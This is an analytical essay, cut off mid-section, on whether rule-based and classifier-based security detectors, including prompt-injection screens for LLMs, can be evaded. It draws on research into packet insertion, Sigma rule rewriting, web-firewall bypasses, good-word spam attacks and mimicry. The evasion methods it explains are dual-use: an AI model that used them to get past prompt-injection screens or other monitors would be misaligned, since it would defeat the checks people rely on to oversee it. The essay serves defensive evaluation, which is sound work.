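# Can deterministic, non-generative security classifiers be evaded?

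## The claim of immunity and the terms needed to judge it

In computer security, a detector is any program that labels an input malicious or benign. Spam filters, antivirus engines and network intrusion alarms are all detectors. Newer detectors screen text sent to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, for prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. Some of these newer detectors are LLMs themselves. Others use written rules or a trained model that returns only a score.

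Vendors often promote the rules and the score-only models as the safer choice. These detectors are deterministic, meaning the same version always gives the same output for the same input. They are also non-generative, meaning they produce a label or a score and no text, and so have no instructions to follow. Both properties are real and useful, but whether they also stop an attacker who studies the detector and changes the attack is a separate question.

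### What vendors claim

Lakera, which sells a screen of this kind, argues in an undated post against using one LLM to judge the prompts sent to another. The judge has to read the attacker's text, and text steers LLMs, so the judge shares a weakness with the model it protects. Lakera's own prompt defence uses classifiers trained to recognise the patterns of an injection. The company argues that a classifier does not try to follow instructions and therefore cannot be prompt injected "in the same way". It adds that a classifier behaves consistently on the same input, so customers can test it, audit its decisions and tune its sensitivity.

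This is a weaker claim than immunity. "In the same way" leaves room for other ways, and Lakera says the attack surface is different, not that there is none. It also lists evaluation under adaptive attacks and ongoing maintenance among the requirements for a real defence. But the post includes the slogan that a defence open to prompt injection is no defence. A hurried buyer may wrongly conclude that anything that resists prompt injection is a defence, when something can resist prompt injection without stopping any attacks.

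In its product documentation, Lakera describes the managed guardrails as a combination of machine learning, language models and rule-based filters. That description covers the whole product, including content moderation and data leakage, so it does not contradict the post about prompt defence. However, a buyer has to ask which component has the advertised properties.

Smaller projects make bolder claims. CLI Agent Harness' *AI Aikido* has the subtitle "Neutralizing Prompt Injection with Determinism" and promises to remove the LLM from the security path. PromptShield's *Secure LLM Inputs* advertises a deterministic scan for invisible characters, look-alike letters and characters that reverse the direction of text, after which "only clean, verified prompts reach the LLM". On that description, a hostile instruction typed in ordinary visible letters would count as clean. The claim is also older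 than LLMs. Dark Reading's *Deep Instinct Launches First Commercially Available, Real-Time Cybersecurity Solution* is the launch release for a malware detector built on neural networks. It states without qualification that zero-day threats (attacks through flaws that the defenders do not yet know of) are "immediately detected and prevented".

Other sellers acknowledge limits. OpenRouter warns in *Prompt injection*, its documentation for a pattern-matching detector, that the method "is not exhaustive" and may miss sophisticated or novel techniques. Arcjet acknowledges in *AI agent security* that novel phrasing, unusual subject matter and non-English text all degrade a classifier, and that customers will not notice unless they measure its performance on their own traffic. BlackBerry's Cylance antivirus product used models that were not LLMs, and researchers found a way past it that did not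 require giving the models an instruction. After they published it, BlackBerry (2019) wrote that people seeking to bypass such models would keep looking for new vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, treated the Cylance flaw as one instance of a broader weakness in machine learning and did not expect "an easy solution".

### Three properties that the claim runs together

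Repeatable output is the easiest of the three to verify, and it has a practical value largely unrelated to attackers. Cycode, which sells application security tools, identifies that value as auditability in *Deterministic vs. Non-Deterministic vs. Probabilistic AI in AppSec*: because the tool's verdicts don't shift between runs, a team can rerun a fixed set of tests, confirm that the tool still catches every known bad pattern, and show an auditor the chain from input to output.

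LLMs can be made repeatable too, though, so repeatability does not distinguish classifiers from them. An LLM normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates. An operator can switch off the randomness so that the LLM always picks the most likely candidate, which makes it deterministic apart from small numerical differences that some hardware introduces. It will then give the same verdict on a hostile prompt each time, even if that verdict is wrong. Repeatability also holds only until the system is updated. Lakera says that its system uses every attempted attack as a signal to improve. That may well help detection, but it means a test result applies only to the version tested.

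A classifier that doesn't follow instructions can't be evaded by telling it what to answer. If an attacker adds a sentence to a prompt telling whoever is screening it to answer "safe", an LLM judge might obey, but a classifier that adds up word scores only has a few more words to add. This advantage explains why careful designs let fixed rules decide clear cases. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* describes one such design, in which an LLM judges the ambiguous cases and written rules overrule it whenever an input unambiguously breaks a policy. Those rules don't cover the ambiguous cases, which an attacker would prefer to exploit.

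Buyers usually want a detector that resists an adaptive attacker, who knows that a defence is there and changes the attack in response. Evasion means changing a malicious input so that it still works but the detector labels it benign. One of Lakera's complaints about LLM judges is that small changes of wording can flip their decisions. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to other detectors, whether they use written rules or neural networks. If a detector labels at least one text malicious and at least one benign, the first text can be turned into the second by changing one word at a time. At some step the label has to flip, so two texts that differ by a single word get different labels. Every such detector is therefore sensitive to some small changes, but this does not prove that it can be evaded, because the attack may have stopped working before the label flipped.

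### Kinds of detector

People write the conditions that a rule-based detector checks. These may be signatures (exact fragments of known malware) or patterns that match a family of similar strings. OpenRouter's detector uses such patterns and undoes some simple disguises. For instance, it closes up letters that a sender has spaced apart, then checks the text again. Michno's *12 Ways Attackers Bypass Prompt Injection Scanners* describes a larger example, an open-source scanner called ClawGuard, which has 245 patterns in 15 languages and 12 stages of preprocessing. The article's defences are for the 12 evasions it lists, not for every evasion.

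A statistical classifier gets its decision function from a fitting procedure, which finds the settings that best separate collected examples of malicious and benign inputs. Such methods include naive Bayes, which combines the evidence of individual words as if they were independent, and tree ensembles, which pool the predictions of many small decision trees. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds the core of a prompt screen without a language model, from two old components that take little computation. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one per word, and each number grows with the word's frequency in that text and shrinks with its frequency across the whole collection. A linear support vector machine then assigns a weight to each word and sets the boundary that leaves the widest gap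 between the two classes.

Unlike signature detectors, which look for known attacks, anomaly detectors model normal activity and flag whatever departs from it, so they can detect attacks nobody has seen before. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes a classic design by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues. The detector records a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another process. During normal operation, it stores every run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards it counts the runs that are missing from the store, and a high count suggests an intrusion. Wagner and Soto considered signature detectors so easy to evade ("child's play") that they left them out of the study and concentrated on anomaly detectors as the harder target.

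The vocabulary starts becoming misleading with small neural text classifiers. Most descend from BERT, a neural network that learned about language by filling in words deleted from a large body of text. BERT reads a whole passage at once and represents each word using the words around it. Developers can add an output layer and train the network to sort texts into classes. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* uses a model from this family, DeBERTa, that the company trained further on injections and normal prompts. It returns 1 for an injection and 0 otherwise. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which Mozilla.ai documents on a page titled *Prompt Guard*, comes in a multilingual version with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and an English-only version with 22 million.

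These classifiers are language models, but they generate no text, so "non-generative" describes them correctly. "Without a language model" is a stricter condition, which the word-weight classifier of Rao and colleagues meets and DeBERTa does not. A claim that a screen is "not LLM-based" falls somewhere between these two conditions, depending on how large a language model has to be before the vendor counts it as an LLM.

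Comet's *Prompt injection model* describes a detector, Opik Guard, that has features of both a classifier and a text generator. It has 1.5 billion parameters, and Comet calls it a "Small Language Model". It answers with one token (a unit of text, here the word "true" or "false"), and the software converts the scores of those two tokens into a probability that the input is an attack. This output makes it a classifier, though its construction resembles a text generator restricted to one word. Whether an attacker could sway the model by addressing it directly depends on how Comet trained it, not on the length of its answer.

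### Features, thresholds and errors

Every detector bases its decision on features, which are measured properties of an input, rather than on the attack itself. According to Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, a malware detector's parser first takes the file apart and extracts the features, which can be any aspect of the file that a program can interpret or measure. A mathematical algorithm then analyses them, without access to anything the parser left out. Wagner and Soto give an example from intrusion detection. Most of the intrusion detectors they knew recorded the name of each system call but ignored its arguments, so opening a harmless library and opening the file of stored passwords looked identical.

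An invented mail filter will serve as the example throughout. It has five features, each either present in a message or absent, and each with a weight:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| the word "invoice" | +3.0 |
| the word "urgent" | +2.0 |
| a link to an external site | +1.5 |
| the word "meeting" | −1.0 |
| the word "thanks" | −2.0 |

The filter adds up the weights of the features it finds in a message and blocks the message if the total is 4.0 or more. This total, or score, is s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not. Features have positive weights if they were more common in fraudulent mail when the filter was fitted, and negative weights if they were more common in ordinary mail. If a scammer sends a false bill that reads "Urgent: your invoice is overdue, pay here" and includes a link, the score is 3.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 6.5, and the filter blocks the message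 every time it arrives. The filter is deterministic, non-generative and free of any language model, so it has every property the vendors advertise, and it is small enough to check by hand.

The threshold, the score at which the label changes, is 4.0. Commercial detectors also have thresholds, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Mend's *Prompt injection detection* lists 0.6 as the default minimum probability for a hit, Protect AI's usage example has 0.5, and Comet lets the customer choose. Comet adds that a score of 0.9 means 90% confidence "every time". That can be accurate on average for inputs like those it was checked on, but inputs that an attacker writes to get a low score are not like those.

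Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector labels malicious, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it labels malicious. Raising the threshold can lower the false positive rate, but it can also lower the detection rate. Suppose a genuine supplier sends a bill with the word "invoice" and a link to its payment page. The message scores 4.5 and the filter blocks it, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold to 5.0 lets the bill through, and the filter still blocks the scam that scored 6.5. But the same scam without the word "urgent" also scores 4.5, so it would now get through too.

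False positives limit how strict a detector can be, because lowering its threshold to stop more attacks also tends to block more legitimate messages. If 100 of 10,000 messages are malicious, a filter with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% blocks 99 malicious messages and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so half of the messages it blocks are legitimate. Arcjet calls false positives the real operational cost of its kind of detector, and names developer tools as the worst case because their users routinely discuss prompts and instructions for legitimate reasons.

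Published scores often combine both kinds of error in one figure. Michno reports an F1 of 99.0% for ClawGuard on 262 test cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. On a set of that size, a score of 99.0% allows about five mistakes at most. That is a good result on those cases, but it doesn't measure how the scanner performs against an attacker who has read its 245 patterns, which anyone can do because ClawGuard is open source. Michno himself cites research in which evasion techniques got past prompt-injection detectors up to 93% of the time.

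Comet goes a step beyond the usual practice by testing Opik Guard on attacks from a different source than its training data. This guards against rewarding a detector that has merely memorised its examples. The attacks are novel to the model, but Comet describes them as a collection of existing ones, so they are presumably not adaptive attacks, which are written to beat a particular detector.

### What the attacker knows, changes and asks

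Whether a detector can be evaded depends on the attacker, starting with what the attacker knows. In the white-box case, the attacker has the complete detector, including its weights and threshold. In the black-box case, the attacker sees at most the detector's outputs. Between these are attackers who know roughly which features matter, or who have built a similar detector from similar data. For the mail filter, an example is a scammer who has never seen the table of weights but has guessed that "invoice" counts against him.

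Wagner and Soto assume an attacker who knows how the detector works, and their reasons still hold. If a product is popular and runs at many sites, its maker will find it extremely hard to keep the code from leaking. An attacker may also be able to predict part of an anomaly detector's record of normal behaviour. Each machine builds its own record, but system software behaves much the same on machines with the same operating system and configuration, so an attacker can examine several such machines and keep only the behaviour common to all of them. The resulting list is incomplete but sufficient for the attacks they studied. They acknowledge that they did not test how well this kind of prediction works in practice. Buyers should still find out whether a defence depends on the attacker's ignorance or would work even if its details were published.

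An attacker who disguises an input must keep the attack working. A scammer controls every word of the message but has to keep some request for money and some means of collecting it. A malware author can rearrange a file a great deal, provided it still runs. Someone injecting a prompt needs the text to keep steering the model that the detector protects. These constraints are the defender's main advantage, because a detector that could measure exactly what the attack needs would leave little room for disguise. Some attackers can also poison the detector, which means influencing the data or rules used to build or update it. If a detector learns from incoming traffic, anyone who can send traffic has an opportunity to poison it.

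An attacker's chances also depend on what he can learn by probing, which means submitting inputs to a detector to learn from its answers how it decides. He may see the full score, only the label, or only indirect evidence, such as whether a test message reached a mailbox he owns. The number of tries he gets and whether anyone notices them also matter. Determinism helps the attacker here, because a message that scores 6.5 today will score 6.5 tomorrow, and he can rely on that score as much as an auditor can.

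### Immunity as an empty intersection

Wagner and Soto define immunity using two sets. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector accepts without raising an alarm. Let M be the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's goal, including the original attack and every variant with the same effect. The overlap, A ∩ M, contains exactly the inputs that achieve the attacker's goal undetected. Evasion is possible if and only if A ∩ M has at least one member, so a detector is immune only if A ∩ M is empty.

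They wrote this for sequences of system calls. Both sets were regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, so a program can compute their overlap and quickly check whether it is empty. When they ran that check on one published anomaly detector, they eventually found a member. Nobody can compute the overlap for a mail filter, because nobody can write down the set of all messages that would persuade an accountant to pay a false bill. A tester can still refute a claim of immunity by finding one member of A ∩ M, but a thousand blocked attacks show only that those thousand were not members.

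Immunity alone is easy to achieve. A filter that blocks all mail is immune because A, the set of inputs it accepts, is empty and so contains nothing malicious, but it also blocks all legitimate mail. Immunity is much harder to combine with a low false positive rate, because A must then contain nearly all legitimate input. That makes A large and varied, and an attacker needs to find only one malicious input in it. A deterministic detector must also give the same label to inputs with identical features, so if one is malicious and another is legitimate, it will misclassify one of them. Arcjet describes attacks in which the text contains nothing for a classifier to score, and calls this "the ceiling on the entire mechanism, not a tuning problem".

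A non-empty intersection may have many members that are easy to find, or so few that finding one takes months of expert work. Wagner and Soto considered their single case enough to establish that a risk exists, but not enough to measure its size. A detector that is not immune can still be worth buying if it makes evasion difficult, but then the vendor needs evidence of how difficult evasion is.

Determinism means that the same inputs belong to A for as long as the version stays the same, but it doesn't limit what A contains. For example, the mail filter's highest possible score is 6.5, because only three of its weights are positive. If the threshold is set at 7.0, the filter accepts every message, so A includes the whole of M even though the filter is still deterministic. Being non-generative removes one way of getting an input into A, which is persuading the judge to accept it. The other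 ways still need to be examined.

Some of the trust in the word "deterministic" may come from SQL injection, a related problem in which an attacker types text into a form and a database runs part of it as a command. WithSecure's *Domain-specific prompt injection detection* contrasts this with prompt injection. SQL injection has deterministic solutions. The standard one sends the database the command first, with gaps in it, and then the user's text separately, so that the database treats whatever fills the gaps as data. When a programmer applies this correctly, no typed string can change the command, so there are no working variants of the attack to detect. The guarantee comes from separating commands from data. Natural language has no clear separation between the two, as WithSecure points out, so a detector that reads prompts has to infer it from features.

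With the filter's threshold back at 4.0, A is the set of all messages that score below 4.0, and M is the set of all messages that would get the recipient to pay the false bill. The scammer's first attempt is in M, but its score of 6.5 puts it outside A, and he can write another.

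## Rewriting an attack so that detection rules miss it

The scammer replaces "invoice" with "bill" and sends the message again, asking for the same money through the same link. The new message scores 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, which is below the threshold, so it reaches the accountant. The filter is working as designed and will give this message the same score every time. It has a weight for the word "invoice", but the fraud depends only on the word's meaning, which other words can convey just as well.

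Written rules have the same weakness. A rule describes one or a few forms of an action, but most actions on a computer can take many equivalent forms. An attacker can also change only the attack's packaging, so that the detector and the attack's target interpret the same input differently.

### Two readings of the same packets

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied monitors that copy network traffic and search it for signs of attack. Most commercial monitors at the time searched for fixed strings. One well-known attack abused a web server script called "phf", so a monitor would look for that string in requests to the server.

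However, a request travels as a series of numbered packets, which may arrive damaged, duplicated or out of order. The target machine discards the bad packets, sorts the rest and joins them. The monitor has to do the same separately, with different software and often from a different point on the network. If the two handle even one packet differently, the monitor may search text that the target never received.

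In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the target rejects. Suppose an attacker sends "phf" one letter at a time and adds a packet containing "X" with a wrong checksum, the number a receiver uses to detect damage. The target discards the "X" and reads "phf". A monitor that doesn't verify checksums keeps the "X", reads "phXf" and raises no alarm. Ptacek and Newsham use the word "evasion" more narrowly than usual, only for the reverse case, in which the target accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor misses part of the attack.

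A stricter monitor is less open to insertion but more open to evasion in this narrow sense, so the monitor has to be exactly as strict as the target. But targets handle the same packets differently. When two fragments of a packet overlap and disagree, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, sometimes kept the newer data. The same fragments could therefore form different messages on different machines. The packets alone don't determine which message the target will assemble, so the monitor also needs information about which operating system the target runs.

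Ptacek and Newsham tested four products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and a beta version of Network Flight Recorder, a programmable monitoring engine that customers could turn into an intrusion detector. They wrote 27 tests that varied how packets carried the phf request, and used a real machine as the target to check what arrived. All four products caught the plain request, but none caught it in any of the fragmentation tests that the researchers could run, even when the fragments arrived complete and in order.

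The other results were more mixed. RealSecure and Network Flight Recorder failed all three tests that used malformed packets for insertion, but SessionWall-3 passed all three. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it describes every system as vulnerable to each of the attacks. SessionWall-3 did lose track of a connection when the researchers sent it fake requests to open one. The researchers did not run some of the tests on NetRanger because they had to borrow another organisation's installation.

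These versions are long obsolete, and many of the faults were ordinary bugs that a vendor could fix by checking a checksum. The ambiguity about overlapping fragments is more serious because the monitor can follow the networking standards and still reconstruct the wrong message. In either case the rule was sound, but the monitor applied it to the wrong text.

### One command, several spellings

Many organisations collect logs from all their computers in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which checks the logs against detection rules. Sigma is an open format for such rules, and volunteers maintain a large public collection of them. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of Sigma repositories, a Sigma rule is a pattern that the system checks against each log record without using information from earlier records.

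Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, tested how easily an attacker could evade these rules. They took all 292 rules on Windows process creation (the start of a program) from the February 2021 collection, or 41% of its rules. The largest share of these rules' search terms, 45%, applied to the command line, the text that names the program and its options.

For each rule, the researchers read the threat reports it cited and tried to run the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine. They confirmed in the log that the rule matched, then looked for another command line that did exactly the same thing without matching. They counted it as an evasion only if it also triggered no Sigma rules beyond those the original command had triggered.

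In one example from Uetz and colleagues, a rule for suspicious downloads searched for "-O", an option in the standard download program curl that saves a file under the name it has on the server. The rule missed the same download when the user typed the option's long form, "--remote-name". Someone who prefers long options would evade the rule without meaning to, and the researchers count such accidental misses as evasions too.

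They used five kinds of rewriting, none of which requires much skill. One was replacing an expression with a synonym, as in the curl example. The others were inserting characters that the program ignores, leaving out characters that it doesn't need, changing the order of the options, and writing a value in a different notation.

With these five techniques, Uetz and colleagues fully evaded 110 of the rules (38%). They partly evaded another 19 (7%), meaning they got past at least one of a rule's alternative conditions but not all of them. They suspected that a further 51 could be evaded but couldn't confirm it, usually because they didn't have the software the rule covered, most of which was malware. Another 12 rules were broken and didn't detect even what they were written to detect. For the remaining 100 rules, they reported no actual or suspected evasion.

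Adding the missing spelling to the rule works for curl's long option, but the number of variants multiplies quickly. A command with five places where the attacker can choose among three spellings can be written in 3⁵ = 243 ways. A looser pattern would cover more of them, but it would also match more legitimate commands. Uetz and colleagues conclude that it is practically impossible to fix the affected rules so that they catch every evasion.

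The researchers' percentages are for one type of rule at one date, and for an attacker who can choose the command line freely. The researchers found no reliable data on how often real attackers evade SIEM rules. But an attacker who suspects that a target uses Sigma can download the rules and test attacks against them privately, so the failed attempts would not appear in the target's logs.

### A classifier trained on the rules

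Uetz and colleagues also built AMIDES, a detector for the evasions that runs alongside the rules. It relies on the observation that a rewritten command usually still looks a lot like the original. The operating system has to be able to use the program's name, and the program has to understand its options, which limits how disguised the command can be when it is logged.

AMIDES first removes quotation marks and similar characters that an attacker can insert almost anywhere. It splits the command into words, drops long numbers and other probable identifiers, and weights the remaining words by TF-IDF, so that rare words count for more. A support vector machine then classifies the command by whether it is closer to the search terms in the rules or to the organisation's own benign commands. Rao and colleagues also used TF-IDF and a support vector machine in their prompt screen. Because AMIDES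 trains on the rules, the organisation doesn't have to collect examples of attacks. When the researchers trained a second classifier on logged attacks instead, it performed almost identically.

They trained AMIDES on two weeks of logs from an enterprise with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two weeks. They also wrote 512 evasions of the evadable rules by hand and added them to these logs. At its default setting, AMIDES caught 358 of the 512 evasions (70%) and raised no false alerts on more than 74 million benign events. It also lists the ten rules that an attacker most probably evaded, and this list included the right rule for 95% of the evasions it caught.

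Having no false alerts is unusual, and that result may depend on the logs. They came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and a few associated applications, and they contained only 266 different program names. Developers and system administrators use a much wider range of commands, and more of those would probably resemble something in a rule. Even on these logs, raising the detection rate from 70% to 75% meant that only about one alert in ten was a real evasion, which works out to roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks.

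The 70% also comes from evasions that weren't written to beat AMIDES. The researchers designed its feature extraction using what they had learned from writing the evasions, many of which worked by inserting characters that AMIDES strips out. So the test shows that AMIDES handles known kinds of rewriting well, but it doesn't show how AMIDES would do against an attacker who had read the paper.

### Changing the program instead of the spelling

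*Catch Me If You Can* (Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a system that generates evasions automatically. It is meant for red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. SPECTRA searches for a different program, or a different arrangement of arguments, that has the same effect as the original command, instead of disguising the command's text.

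The mail filter's owner can counter "inv0ice", spelled with a zero, by adding a step that turns look-alike characters back into letters. That step doesn't help if the scammer writes "the amount you owe us", because the message doesn't contain the word "invoice" even in disguised form. Similarly, a de-obfuscator, which undoes disguises in a command, doesn't help when the attacker uses a different program, because the new command isn't disguised.

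The researchers compared SPECTRA's evasions with the handwritten ones on Sigma's process-creation rules for Windows:

| Measure | Evasions by Uetz and colleagues | Evasions by SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rules covered | 37.6% | 72.9% |
| Share of evasions that de-obfuscators reversed | 78.1% | 4.5% |
| Share of evasions detected with no false positives | 69.9% | 22.7% |

The last row gives results for what Shoaib and colleagues call the state-of-the-art evasion detector, presumably AMIDES, since 358 out of 512 is 69.9%. Its detection rate fell by two thirds when the evasions changed, though it still raised no false positives. The rate probably fell because AMIDES compares words, and a command that uses a different program may share too few words with the rule for the classifier to connect them.

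These are the developers' figures for their own tool, and they leave 27.1% of the rules uncovered. Replacing the program is also harder than adding a quotation mark, because the substitute has to be available on the target machine and do everything the attacker needs. But once someone has built a generator, its users don't need to find a substitute themselves. The 38% that Uetz and colleagues fully evaded by hand should therefore be read as a minimum.

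Detection rules that describe an attack as a structure of events instead of a line of text can still miss rewritten attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) tests detection rules against 11 mechanical rewritings of web requests and commands, such as reordering parameters or adding junk ones. One system it tests, Poirot, searches for a graph of connected events. The researchers labelled this graph with the exact values they had recorded from the unmodified attack. For the variants it missed, Poirot found no candidate match and so computed no score. Lowering the threshold therefore couldn't catch them, and Poirot's results were the same at every threshold from 2 to 12.

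### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall sits between the internet and a website and inspects each request before passing it on. It has to recognise attacks written in languages such as SQL, which is used to query databases and allows the same query to be written in many ways. An attacker can insert comments, write numbers differently or add conditions that are always true, and the attack will still work.

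*WAF-A-MoLE* (2020) automates this for SQL injection. The program makes random changes that preserve the effect of the attack, keeps the versions that the firewall scores as less suspicious, and repeats. Its developers used it to bypass published classifiers that rely on machine learning. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) then turned the same program on written rules, namely the Core Rule Set for ModSecurity, an open-source firewall. Its standard configurations could be bypassed too. Learned models and handwritten rules were therefore both open to the same method of attack. (Parameterised queries, the standard solution to SQL injection described earlier, avoid this contest.)

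In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) left the attack text unchanged and altered the rest of the request, so that the firewall and the application again read it differently. A web form that uploads a file sends all its fields in one block of text, separated by a boundary string specified earlier in the request. In one example, the request specified a boundary in two notations. The firewall followed one and read a harmless field, while the application behind it followed the other and read the attack.

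The researchers generated 373,670 requests and sent them through five popular firewalls, with default settings, to common web frameworks, the software libraries that developers build sites on. The requests carried simple attacks that all the standard rule sets blocked in ordinary requests. The researchers counted a bypass only if the framework could parse the request and recover the attack from it. Without that condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses, although many would have been useless to an attacker. After removing changes that made no difference, they had 1,207 unique bypasses.

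The abstract attributes these bypasses to five firewalls, including Amazon's AWS WAF, but the detailed results list AWS WAF as not bypassed, and Akhavani and colleagues later cite its success as evidence that strict parsing works. The count should therefore be four out of five. The tests date from 2024. Since then, Google has paid a bounty for the report, Cloudflare has said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft has said it was replacing the affected rule set with one that addresses the problem.

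AWS WAF's result matters as much as the 1,207 bypasses because it shows that this kind of evasion can be prevented. Unlike the monitors of 1998, a firewall sits in the path of the traffic, so it can reject an ambiguous request or rewrite it before the application receives it. Akhavani and colleagues built a program, HTTP-Normalizer, that does this for one type of request. When they tested it on 63 of their bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight in standard form, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. But this strictness can cause problems for customers who rely on software that sends irregular requests. It also only removes disagreement about how to read a request, so an attack that the firewall reads correctly but has no rule for will still get through.

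### What rules are still good for

Uetz and colleagues accept that rules can be evaded but still argue that they are the best tool available. Organisations rely on rules, they write, because rules find known attacks effectively, are simple to operate, and give each alert a name and a description that help an analyst investigate. Anomaly detectors, by contrast, often produce more false alerts than analysts can handle. *RulePilot* (2025), which presents a tool for writing rules, adds that rules need little computing power.

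This argument is strong when attackers don't adapt. Many reuse tools and commands unchanged, and a rule for a known command will catch them every time. Even an attacker who adapts must evade the rules at every monitored step of an intrusion, and one missed detail can reveal the attack. The security blog lolcads (2025) accounts for this by starting with a realistic attack, recording which Sigma rules fire, and then trying to evade those. This is closer to an attacker's real task than evading 292 rules one by one.

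Rules can also detect the rewriting itself. Elastic's *Command Obfuscation via Unicode Modifier Letters* documents a rule that looks for unusual Unicode letters in commands. Few legitimate users have reason to type these letters, so an attacker who uses them to avoid one rule will trigger another. This approach works for rewrites that look unusual, but not for curl's "--remote-name", a documented option that legitimate users also type.

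When a rule raises too many false alerts, its maintainers often add an exclusion, such as "unless this user account started the program". *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Each one reduces false alerts but also lets more inputs past the detector. If the rules are in a public repository, attackers can read the exclusions too.

Being able to audit a rule is useful but has limits. Because the Sigma rules are readable, Uetz and colleagues could find the 12 broken ones, and the maintainers fixed four of them in response to their report. But those rules had been open to inspection while failing to detect what they were written for. An auditor can see what a rule matches by reading it, but finding out what it misses requires working out other ways of doing the same thing and trying them.

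A buyer can reasonably keep rules for known attacks and add a learned detector such as AMIDES to catch simple rewritings of them. The combination still catches everything the rules alone would catch. But attackers can study the learned detector too. They might evade it by adding words to a malicious command that are common in the organisation's benign commands, a method Uetz and colleagues describe but did not test.

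## Making an attack look like normal activity

The scammer can also keep the original message and add to it. He leaves "Urgent: your invoice is overdue, pay here" and its link unchanged, then adds "Thanks, and see you at the meeting" at the end. The suspicious features still add 6.5 to the score, but "thanks" and "meeting" subtract 3.0, so the total is 3.5 and the message reaches the accountant. Adding only "thanks" would have left the score at 4.5, high enough for the filter to block the message.

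Mimicry is evasion by making malicious activity resemble what the detector accepts as normal. It matters most against anomaly detectors, which flag everything unfamiliar. Rewording an attack may not get it past them, because the new wording is probably unfamiliar too. The attacker has to work out what the detector treats as familiar and supply that. Spam filters are the simplest example of how much familiar material an attacker needs.

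### Adding good words to spam

The mail filter's weights are invented, but a naive Bayes filter also adds up weights. It calculates each one by comparing how often a word appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

weight = log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail) )

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word found in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail gets a weight of log(1/4), or about −1.4. The word gets the same weight even if the sender pasted it in from a list.

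Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, judged that spammers' random additions and similar tricks had so far met with little success against statistical filters. They also thought the variety of filters in use made it harder for any single attack to work widely.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much a better choice of words could help spam get past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then tested them on 10,000 later messages. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter fits all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both thresholds to give a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, though some of it came from users mislabelling their mail. The filters were more vulnerable in a brief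 test at 5%.

Lowd and Meek then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, any set of words with weights adding up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. They calculated how many words a spammer would need from different lists, using four collections of ordinary English, such as news articles and online discussions:

| Words added | Needed against naive Bayes | Needed against maximum entropy |
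|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number works | no number works |
| The most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

Random words made the spam look worse because spammers had already used them so much that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites Lowd and Meek as showing that adding random or common words doesn't work against naive Bayes. The first two rows of the table support that, but a competent spammer would use the word list in the last row, which he can compile from public text and his own spam without any access to the filter. If he can also send test messages and learn which ones the filter blocks, 30 words are enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

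The figures in the table are estimates from average word weights, and some exceed the number of words in the list. They also show that a filter's accuracy on ordinary spam does not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But its most useful word for a spammer had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so adding two words with that weight would get the median message past the filter.

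Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining helped, especially when they gave recent messages extra weight. Virus Bulletin describes another proposal, to treat a word as neutral if an outsider could easily guess that the recipient uses it. In the mail filter, setting "thanks" and "meeting" to zero would raise the padded scam's score back to 6.5. But it would also raise the score of a genuine supplier's bill that contains a link and the word "thanks" from 2.5 to 4.5, and the filter would block it. Monotone classifiers, in which added content can never lower the score, also can't count such words as evidence that a message is legitimate.

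### Hiding an intrusion among system calls

Padding a message works because the filter ignores word order. Wagner and Soto wanted to know whether padding would also work against a detector that checks the order of events. They chose pH, which follows the design by Forrest and colleagues, because it was the only working system of its kind whose source code they could obtain.

Like that design, pH stores a program's normal sequences of six system calls and looks for unfamiliar ones, but it also slows the program down when it finds them. If m of the last 128 sequences are unfamiliar, pH delays each call by 2ᵐ units of time, so ten unfamiliar sequences cause a delay of 1,024 units per call.

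Wagner and Soto trained pH on wuftpd, a file server program, by running hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then confirmed that pH detected an existing attack script that exploits a flaw in wuftpd. The script first takes control of the program without making any system calls, so pH can detect the attack only from what the attacker does next.

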